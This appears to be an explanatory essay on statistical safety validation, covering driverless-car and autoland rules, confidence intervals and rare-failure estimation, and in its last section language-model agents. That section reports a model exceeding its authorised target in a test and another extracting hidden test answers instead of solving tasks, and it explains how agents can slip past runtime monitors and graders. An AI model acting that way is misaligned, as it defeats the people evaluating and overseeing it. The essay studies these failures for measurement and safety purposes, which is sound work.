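The United Nations rules of 2026 contain no such number. A UN forum approved them in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They consist of a Global Technical Regulation, which each country may turn into national law, and UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries recognise each other's approvals. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July, and the draft counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. That fits the January 2027 date a UN official gave in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

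The draft technical regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account by the law firm Sidley. Manufacturers instead have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The draft does say that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, this limits the number of collisions the system may cause to zero, which no amount of testing could confirm.

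Regulation 185 also sets a general standard that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under GlobalAutoRegs' draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they apply this standard, and no single approach is presumed better. This flexibility is understandable while the technology is changing quickly, but it lets two manufacturers measure their cars against different imaginary drivers, which would make their safety cases hard to compare.

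### Why automatic landing has two limits

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more specific about systems that land an airliner automatically. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) gives two acceptable probabilities for each kind of bad landing:

| Event | Average | One condition at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the runway threshold | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
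| Touchdown too far along the runway | 1 in a million (beyond 823 m) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 914 m) |
| Landing gear more than 21 m from the centre line | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Load above the structural limit | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller hits the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

For the average, all conditions vary as they would in service. For the last column, one condition, such as the aircraft's weight, stays at its most adverse value while the others vary. (Wind has its own rule, in which the acceptable probability depends on how often pilots meet winds that strong.)

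An average can hide a large risk that is confined to rare conditions. Suppose one landing in 1,000 is on a runway with the steepest permitted slope, and compare three landing systems:

| System | Failure probability, other runways | Failure probability, steepest runways | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million | Meets only the average limit |
| Second | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 | Meets only the worst-condition limit |
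| Third | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 200,000 | About 1 in 2 million | Meets both |

The first system's average is excellent, but a crew based at an airport with the steepest slope would face odds of 1 in 2,000 on every landing there. EASA's guidance on individual runways supports this reading of the second limit. The average values cover all runways an aircraft might use, but the slope and altitude at a particular airport are known, so the assessment can use the worst-condition values instead.

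The European Union's indicative figure for driving is an aggregate, with no equivalent second limit. A car that was very safe in dry weather but dangerous in snow could meet it if snow were rare enough. Other parts of the regulation reduce this problem. The manufacturer must declare the conditions in which the system may operate, which can exclude snow, and the car must avoid certain collisions with vehicles that cut in, whatever the weather. A cap on the death rate in each major type of condition still seems a sensible addition, though it would be even harder to check than the aggregate.

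### Which human drivers?

Comparing a system with human drivers requires choosing which drivers to compare it with. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation published in June, lists three standards that the country's law reform bodies had considered: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The department proposes the first.

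A competent and careful driver is a stricter standard than the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose such people account for 10% of driving and crash ten times as often as everyone else. The average crash rate is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the rate of attentive drivers. An autonomous car that matched the average would crash nearly twice as often as an attentive driver.

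Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought that even matching a careful driver was too low a standard for a machine. Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard. That objection is fair, but it also applies to the careful-driver standard, since ordinary crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest.

The department's main evidence on actual performance comes from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States. The crash figures cover 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, and the insurance figures cover 25.3 million miles:

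| Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Crashes with serious injuries | 85% |
| Crashes that injure pedestrians | 92% |
| Crashes that injure cyclists | 82% |
| Crashes that injure motorcyclists | 82% |
| Insurance claims for property damage | 88% |
| Insurance claims for bodily injury | 92% |

These reductions are large enough that a fairly big error in the benchmark would not erase them. If the average driver crashed 1.9 times as often as an attentive one, an 85% reduction against the average driver would still be about 70% against the attentive driver.

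The evidence has weaknesses, though. Waymo carried out the crash research itself and supplied the data for the insurance study. The result also depends on how well the human benchmark matches the streets the taxis use and the times of day they drive, and on how many minor human crashes go unreported. The department adds that the findings concern one operator and may not apply to others or to Britain.

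They are also weak evidence about deaths. At one death per 100 million km, human drivers would have, on average, about 0.9 fatal accidents over 56.7 million miles (91 million km). A fleet that is as safe as human drivers could easily have none or two over that distance. Serious injuries are more common than deaths and so give a clearer comparison, but nobody knows whether deaths fall by the same percentage as serious injuries.

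### Three collisions in 10,000 runs

Simulation makes it cheap to collect more runs, but rare failures are a problem there too. In *Policy Validation*'s head-on aircraft encounter, the chapter's optimal policy led to 3 collisions in 10,000 simulated runs. The estimated failure probability is 0.0003. The usual measure of its accuracy is the standard error, the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of the number of runs:

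$$\text{SE} = \frac{0.0173}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.000173$$

A common 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Here it runs from −0.4 to 6.4 collisions per 10,000 runs. A negative number of collisions is impossible, and the upper end is misleading too. The method requires the estimate to be roughly normally distributed, which it isn't with only three failures.

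The exact Clopper–Pearson interval uses the probabilities of the counts directly. Its upper end is the failure probability at which 3 or fewer collisions would happen 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the one at which 3 or more would. This gives 0.6 to 8.8 collisions per 10,000 runs, so the true risk could be nearly three times the estimate or about a fifth of it. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees the stated confidence, whereas Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) point out in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* that most popular intervals for a failure probability do not.

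(A Bayesian analysis is another option. If the tester starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely, the three collisions give a range of 1.1 to 8.8 per 10,000. A different starting assumption would give a different range.)

The accuracy of an estimated failure rate depends more on the number of failures than on the number of runs. For rare failures, the standard error as a share of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of failures. With three failures, it is 58%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures, or about 330,000 runs if one run in 3,300 fails.

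The same arithmetic applies to crash records. Suppose an automated fleet had 3 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20. That is a reduction of 85%, but the exact interval for the fleet runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. The true reduction could be anything from 56% to 97%, even if the figure of 20 were known perfectly.

### What a perfect record proves

If nothing fails in $n$ runs, the estimated failure probability is zero and so is the standard error. The usual interval then shrinks to a single point at zero, as if ten good runs proved perfection. The exact method still works. A system with failure probability $p$ gets through $n$ independent runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would produce such a record at least 5% of the time satisfies

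$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure probability is below $3/n$. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.3%.

The rule works for hours as well. To show a rate below one death in 10 million hours, a fleet needs about 30 million hours without a death. That is 1.5 billion km at 50 km/h. The European Union generally limits registrations of a driverless vehicle type to 1,500 a year, although it has now lifted this limit for valet parking. If 1,500 vehicles each drove ten hours a day, they would need five and a half years. Each death along the way raises the requirement:

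| Deaths so far | Hours needed to show a rate below 1 in 10 million hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million |
| 1 | 47 million |
| 2 | 63 million |
| 3 | 78 million |

A car that only just meets the limit, with a true rate of one death in 10 million hours, has a 5% chance of passing this test by driving 30 million hours without a death. A car twice as safe as required has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the car is too dangerous.

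Strictly speaking, a software update that changes how the car drives creates a new system under test, and the count of hours starts again. A manufacturer can argue that the old hours still count because the update was small, but that is an engineering argument with no statistical guarantee.

For automatic landing, showing by test flights alone that the system meets a failure limit of one in a million would take 3 million landings without a failure. EASA notes that test programmes have typically used 100. If all 100 succeed, the upper bound on the failure probability is 3%, which is 30,000 times the limit. The evidence for one in a million comes from simulation, and the test landings are used to check that the simulation behaves like the aircraft.

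### Making failures happen more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations by making dangerous conditions more common than they are in reality and then correcting for it. The tester draws runs from a different distribution $P'$, called the proposal distribution, and weights each run by how much more or less likely it would be under the real one, $P$:

$$P_{\text{fail}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{\tau_i \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{P(\tau_i)}{P'(\tau_i)}$$

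Suppose a severe gust occurs in one run out of 1,000 and causes a failure half the time, and nothing else causes failures. The true failure probability is 0.0005. In 1,000 ordinary runs, a tester would most likely see no failure. If the simulator instead produces the gust in half of the runs, about 250 of the 1,000 runs fail. Each failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0005. Its standard error is about 5.5% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 670,000 runs for the same accuracy.

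*Policy Validation* tries importance sampling on a harder version of its aircraft problem, in which the encounter starts 20 seconds before the aircraft pass instead of 40. A coarse model of the problem is used to find the heights and vertical rates most likely to lead to a collision, and the proposal distribution starts more runs from those values. With the same number of runs, importance sampling produced 939 collisions and ordinary sampling produced 246. Importance sampling came close to the final estimate within 10,000 runs, while ordinary sampling needed about 50,000.

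The ideal proposal distribution would produce only failures, in proportion to how likely each one is. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single run would give it exactly. But constructing this distribution requires knowing that probability, so testers instead use their knowledge of what makes the system fail to choose a proposal.

Relying on that knowledge can produce a badly wrong estimate. If, in the gust example, a sensor fault also causes a failure in one out of 1,000 runs without a gust, the true failure probability rises to about 0.0015. The simulator still includes a gust in half of its 1,000 runs, so the sensor fault can appear only in the other 500, and there is a 61% chance that it never does. The tester would then report a failure probability of 0.0005, a third of the true value, with a small standard error. If the fault appeared once, its weight of 2 would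 raise the estimate to about 0.0025. A sudden jump like this is a sign that the proposal distribution undersamples something important, but the absence of a jump doesn't rule this out.

The weights also depend on $P$. If severe gusts really occur in one run out of 100, the estimate is ten times too low, and running more simulations won't correct it.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Another approach uses the near misses in ordinary driving to estimate how often collisions should happen. It is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies unusually large or small values. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which values exceed a sufficiently extreme level approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

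$$P(\text{excess} > y) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ describes the typical size of an excess, and the shape $\xi$ describes how quickly large excesses become rare. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. When $\xi$ is negative, the excess has an upper limit.

Take a metric that measures the time left before a collision becomes unavoidable, and call anything below 1 second a near miss. A fleet records 100 near misses in 100,000 hours. The excess is how far the time falls below 1 second, so an excess of 1 second means a collision. If the fitted scale is 0.1 seconds, the estimated collision rate depends on the shape as follows:

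| Shape $\xi$ | Share of near misses that become collisions | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,024 | $9.8 \times 10^{-7}$ |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of the shape is about 0.1, so the data can't rule out any of these three values. One of them implies that collisions never happen, another that they happen about once in a million hours. The fleet's 100,000 hours are informative, but not enough to distinguish a system well within a limit of $10^{-7}$ from one that exceeds it tenfold. With 10,000 near misses, the standard error would fall to 0.01, and the estimate would be much more useful if the formula still held that far into the tail.

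Extrapolating from near misses to collisions works only if collisions are more extreme versions of the near misses. If a car usually brakes a little late, its worst cases of late braking may well lie on the same curve as the rest. But a car that fails to detect a pedestrian at all may hit them without ever having had a near miss of that kind. System C is an extreme case. It missed by 308 m in 36 of 37 runs and collided in the other, so extrapolating from the 36 safe runs would give a collision rate of zero.

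The choice of metric also matters, as Åsljung found. A recent European Commission test, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When one crash and one stretch of normal driving were picked at random, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identified the crash 88% of the time, and time to collision 83% of the time. Telling crashes from normal driving this way is useful for monitoring a fleet, but it doesn't show that either metric can predict a crash rate.

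### Bounds on the mean and the tail

Metric values contain more information than a count of failures, and a tester can use them without assuming a particular distribution. Vincent and colleagues give formulas that bound the mean, value at risk (a quantile), conditional value at risk (the average beyond that quantile) and failure probability. Each bound holds for a finite number of runs, at a confidence level the tester chooses. The formulas depend on the number of runs and their results, not on how complicated the robot is, so they work equally well for a pendulum and a robotic hand with 20 joints.

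The simplest bound uses only the worst run. If 1,000 runs all miss by at least 308 m, the $3/n$ rule gives 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of future runs will miss by less, so that the 0.3% quantile is at least 308 m. For less extreme quantiles, the tester can similarly use the second-worst or tenth-worst run. According to Vincent and colleagues, statisticians have known this type of bound since 1945, but many robot testers still use weaker ones.

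A mean or a tail average is harder to bound because it depends on how bad the unseen 0.3% could be. For miss distance, the worst possible value is zero, a direct hit. The tester can assume that all of the unseen 0.3% are direct hits, which gives these guaranteed values:

| Measure | Guaranteed with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Mean | 307 m |
| Average of the worst 5% | 290 m |
| Average of the worst 1% | 216 m |
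| Average of the worst 0.1% | 0 m |

1,000 perfect runs guarantee a good average for the worst 5% but nothing for the worst 0.1%. If the loss has no upper limit, even its mean has no guaranteed bound without further assumptions, because the unseen runs could have arbitrarily large losses.

These guarantees apply to a system that the tester chose before seeing the results. Suppose a team has 20 candidate controllers, each of which fails in 1% of runs, and accepts any controller that completes 299 runs without a failure. For one controller, this test gives 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%. But each of the 20 has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes and the team wrongly concludes that its failure probability is below 1%.

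A simple correction divides the permitted error of 5% by the number of candidates. Each controller then has to complete about 600 runs, only twice as many as before. Cleaveland's team chose among several controllers by their estimated risk, and Vincent and colleagues criticise them for not mentioning that this requires such a correction. The same problem arises when developers keep adjusting one controller and repeating the test until it passes.

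### When the test differs from use

All of these calculations assume that test runs come from the same distribution as runs in service. Vincent and colleagues list this as one of their two key assumptions, the other being that the runs are independent.

In the aircraft problem, a policy designed for a vertical acceleration of up to 1 m/s² performs poorly in some states if the real limit is 0.25 m/s², because the aircraft takes longer to reach the advised climb or descent. The interval of 0.6 to 8.8 collisions per 10,000 runs doesn't account for this possibility. Running ten million more simulations with the wrong acceleration would make the interval much narrower but wouldn't correct the error.

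Even when the model of each condition is right, a different mix of conditions can change the overall failure rate. Suppose a car has one fatal accident per 10 million hours in dry weather and one per 100,000 hours in snow. If 0.1% of the test hours are in snow, the overall rate is $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. In a region where snow makes up 5% of the hours, the same car would have a rate of $6 \times 10^{-7}$, more than five times as high.

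This is another reason for EASA's second limit. If the failure probability is below 1 in 100,000 even on the steepest permitted slope, it stays below that level however badly the testers have misjudged how often landings take place on such a slope. The limit doesn't protect against several conditions being at their worst together, or against an error in the simulation itself.

Vincent and colleagues show how to widen their bounds to allow for a stated difference between the simulator and reality, but the size of that difference is hard to justify. If the simulator's probability for any event is off by at most 0.001, the true failure probability can be up to 0.001 higher than the simulated one. That allowance is acceptable for a warehouse robot that may drop one parcel in 50. If the limit is one in a million, the allowance is a thousand times the limit, and no practical number of test landings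 could show that a smaller allowance was enough.

Regulators therefore restrict how far a simulation may go beyond the tests. To get automatic landing approved at an altitude of 8,000 feet, a manufacturer can fly the tests at 5,000 feet and simulate the rest. For 10,000 feet, it has to fly the tests at 9,000 feet, and from 11,000 feet upwards EASA gives no credit for simulation. For driverless cars, the European Union does not let simulation replace the required physical tests. These rules are based on engineering judgement and don't produce a confidence level, but they address the largest source of error, which the statistical formulas leave out.

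Trials are independent less often than testers might expect. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so a faulty map or an unusual storm can affect hundreds of them on the same day. Thirty million hours driven in one mild winter don't provide the same evidence as thirty million hours drawn at random from all the conditions the cars will meet. If the dangerous condition happens once every ten years, adding more cars doesn't help, because the chance of recording it depends on how many years the record covers.

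For these reasons, both the European Union and the UN require manufacturers to keep monitoring their vehicles after approval. In the earlier example, 1,500 cars drive about 5.5 million hours a year. The expected number of deaths is 0.55 a year at the indicative rate and 5.5 at ten times that rate. An authority that intervened after three deaths in a year would have a 91% chance of stopping the more dangerous fleet and a 2% chance of stopping one that just meets the indicative rate. But three people would have died by then, so it makes sense for the authority to also track injuries and near misses, even though it can't reliably convert them into a death rate.

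## Do the same measures work for software agents built on language models?

A language model is a program that generates text, and a software agent connects one to tools such as a web browser, a command line or an airline's booking system. Testers can run an agent on the same task dozens of times in an afternoon, which is not possible with landings. But most of what happens in a run is text, so miss distance has no obvious counterpart, and it can be hard to tell even whether a specification is true or false.

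### Messages, tool calls and changed files

The state at each step is the conversation so far plus the contents of any files, accounts and databases the agent can reach. An action is either a message or a tool call, which is a structured command such as "cancel booking 4711". The environment is the user, the tools and the data. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer service tasks, uses a second language model to simulate the customer. Every attempt at a task starts from the same database and instructions for the simulated customer, so attempts differ only because both models generate text partly at random.

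Turning off this randomness doesn't make the runs identical. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned it off wherever the models allowed it, but agents still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others. They attribute the remaining variation to details such as rounding errors and how many other requests a server is handling.

A tester who looks only at an agent's final answer can miss a violation. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives an example of two runs that end with the same answer. The agent searched for and read the relevant files in the first run but retrieved nothing in the second, so only the first run satisfies the rule "look it up before answering".

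### Deleting is easier to define than deceiving

"Never delete a file without confirmation" translates easily into temporal logic:

$$\Box\big(\text{delete}(x) \rightarrow \text{confirmed}(x)\big)$$

Here $\text{confirmed}(x)$ becomes true once the user has agreed to the deletion of file $x$. A tool call has a name and arguments, so a program can detect a deletion and identify the file. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that monitors agents while they run, covers rules like this one, which require one step to come before another, and rules that ban sending data to certain places.

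But the log has to contain the confirmation. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from three existing collections through a temporal-logic monitor. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included times, so for rules about what had happened earlier, the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. The team proposes a standard log format with twelve fields. Even with a perfect log, someone has to think of every route to the forbidden result. For example, an agent with a command line can erase a file's contents without calling the delete tool, by overwriting the file with an empty one.

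"Do not deceive the user" is much harder because there is no agreed predicate for deception. A definition would have to settle whether a statement must be false or only misleading, whether the agent must have had information that contradicted it, and whether intent matters and what would count as intent in a language model. The word "endangered" in the German overtaking rule was also too vague, but it could be defined using distances and braking rates.

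Testers can check narrower rules, such as "if the agent reports that the software tests passed, the log must contain a test run that passed". This rule catches invented results but misses an agent that runs only the easy tests and truthfully reports that they passed. Presenting the rule's violation rate as a rate of deception would therefore be overclaiming.

### Two agents that succeed in 80% of runs

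Suppose agent X succeeds in 80% of runs on every task, while agent Y always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest. Their average success is the same, but repeated attempts separate them:

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one try | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in eight tries | 99.9997% | 80% |
| Eight successes in eight tries | 17% | 80% |

The last row is a measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), here with $k = 8$, which *τ-bench* introduced. The middle row is the older pass@k. If $p$ is the chance of success on a given task, then

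$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\big[p^k\big], \qquad \text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]$$

Pass@k suits programming problems, where automatic tests can pick out an attempt that worked. It is a poor measure for an agent that issues refunds, because a correct second attempt doesn't recover money wrongly refunded in the first.

X and Y both fail in 20% of runs, so a company that handles each request once would see as many failures from one as from the other. Y is still easier to manage, because its failures appear the first time anyone tests a task, and the company can give those tasks to people. X can pass a test and later fail the same task.

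Real agents fall between the two. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the older model GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single tries on retail tasks, and it succeeded in all eight tries on 25% of the tasks. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight tries on 2% of them.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave newer models 20 tries at each of 507 business tasks:

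| Model | At least one success in 20 | All 20 successful |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

Kimi-K3 solved the most tasks at least once, but it can be relied on for fewer than a fifth of them. Claude Opus 5 had the highest share of tasks solved on all 20 tries, 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came second with 46.9%, although it ranked only fifth on single tries, with 58.3%. Its failures must be concentrated on particular tasks, as Y's are.

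The figures in the last column are slightly high because they come from raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 tries still contributes 36%. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 tries on 8.7% of tasks (44 tasks), so the formula in *τ-bench* would give 8.7% instead of 11.8%. Values of pass^k from different papers may not be comparable if the papers use different formulas.

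Pass^k is also an average over tasks, so it may not change if an update fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore compares repeated runs task by task.

### Borrowing from safety engineering

Rabanser and colleagues derived four dimensions of agent reliability from definitions used in aviation, nuclear power and other industries: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, by which they mean limited harm when something goes wrong. One of their twelve metrics, outcome consistency, is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks, where $p$ is the agent's probability of success on a task. Agent Y scores 1 and agent X scores 0.36. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the metric is useful only alongside the success rate.

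The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times, and then again with reworded instructions, faulty tools and altered data formats. Newer models were substantially more accurate but only a little more reliable. Most agents coped well with faulty tools, but many did worse when instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Two benchmarks with one agent design each provide limited evidence about agents in general, but the pattern fits the pass^k results.

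Their safety score is

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They keep this score out of the overall reliability average, because a good average could hide a 1% chance of catastrophe. That is sensible, but the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs and one that commits a severe violation in 1% both score 0.99. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, describes most agent failures as benign and some as catastrophic, which is exactly the case in which an average misleads. Rabanser's team also counts violations separately by severity, and those counts are the better thing to read.

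### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, puts the threshold on the success probability instead. Its staff estimate how long a skilled person needs for each task in a collection that is mostly software work, then fit a curve to an agent's success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The usual curve is

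$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

where $t$ is the human time, $\alpha$ reflects the agent's ability and $\beta$ is how fast the odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. An update in November added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

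A 50% success rate is a low standard for work that nobody checks, but the same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average $\beta$ of roughly 0.6 for its original tasks. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by $\ln 4/0.6 = 2.3$ halvings, or about a factor of five.

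| Success rate | Length relative to the 50% horizon | For a 50% horizon of 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/5 | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1/13 | 1¼ hours |
| 99% | 1/200 | 5 minutes |

The values in the last column are extrapolated, not measured, and the slope varies between models. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's 80% figure as 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, the horizons were 14.5 hours and about one hour, a ratio of 14.

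METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible because of a bug, even a perfect agent could not succeed on more than 99% of them.

A horizon also doesn't show whether an agent resembles X or Y. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent with the fitted probabilities. Six runs of one task therefore provide much less evidence than single runs of six tasks.

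They also found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller step than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The human times are uncertain too. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), shows that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but barely change the rate at which they double.

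Horizons are much shorter on everyday work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses company data to argue that extrapolated benchmark horizons are far too long. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI, compared with 26.7 hours from the extrapolation. Part of this gap may arise because the extrapolation starts from a different index of AI ability. But METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than most jobs and are scored automatically, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. A company deciding what to delegate should measure success on its own tasks.

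### Stopping an action before it happens

Every tool call passes through ordinary software before it takes effect, so a monitor can check the call against a formal rule and block it if it breaks the rule. Aviation has no equivalent, because a monitor can't block a near mid-air collision. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) includes a proof that every run that ends safely under its system complies with the specification.

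How many tasks the agent still completes is an open question. *Soteria* (2026) tested a planner and monitor on airline customer service tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to the benchmark above. Across five runs in which the planner could retry three times, the agent broke no rules and completed 50.8% of the tasks. With eight retries, which cost more, it completed 60.0%.

The agent scored higher with enforcement than without any guardrail on the main measure, which gives credit for a task only if the agent followed the rules. The score leaves out tasks the unguarded agent finished by breaking a rule, and a manager who cares only about finished tasks might see enforcement as a loss. The monitor adds little time, and by blocking bad calls early, it saved the agent from long attempts to repair the damage, especially on longer tasks.

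A perfect record in road tests can depend on luck, but zero violations here doesn't, because the monitor blocks any call that breaks a rule. This holds only if every action goes through the monitor and the rules are right. An agent would also have zero violations if the monitor blocked all its calls, so the completion rate has to be reported alongside the violation count.

Without such a monitor, compliance again has to be estimated statistically. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The improvement is large, but how low a remaining risk the test can establish depends on the number of cases. For example, 100 cases without a violation would only rule out a rate above about 3%.

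### When another language model gives the verdict

Many requirements, such as "the reply must follow company policy", are too vague for a formula, so testers ask a language model to read the trajectory and decide whether the agent met them. Rabanser and colleagues did this for their safety scores and list it as a limitation. The verdict is still "true" or "false", but the grader's mistakes can make it wrong.

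When violations are rare, a grader's false flags can outnumber the real violations it catches. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs, and the grader catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 5% of clean runs. It then flags 0.9% + 4.95%, or about 5.9%, of all runs, and only 15% of its flags are real. A tester who knows both error rates can recover the true 1%. But if the tester thinks the grader wrongly flags 4% of clean runs, the corrected estimate is 2.2%, more than double the true rate.

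Pass^k is even more sensitive to grader errors. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of correct runs at random, a perfect agent has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of passing all 20 tries.

*AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, has its grader judge each trajectory five times and averages the results. Averaging reduces random errors, but it doesn't help when the grader always overlooks the same kind of violation. The choice of grader can also change which agent ranks first, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. Graders are weakest where testers most need judgement. In one of METR's tests, reported by Newsroom America, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

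Fixed answer keys and automatic tests have errors too. A review of *τ-bench* found faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser's team used only the other 26. An agent can also exploit the test. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answer instead of solving the task. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and scored those runs.

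METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review the flagged ones. Their review removes false alarms but can't recover violations that the models and searches missed. To estimate how many violations the grader misses, people also have to read a random sample of the runs it passed. That sample must be large if violations are rare, as in the example above, where the grader misses one violation in every 1,000 runs.
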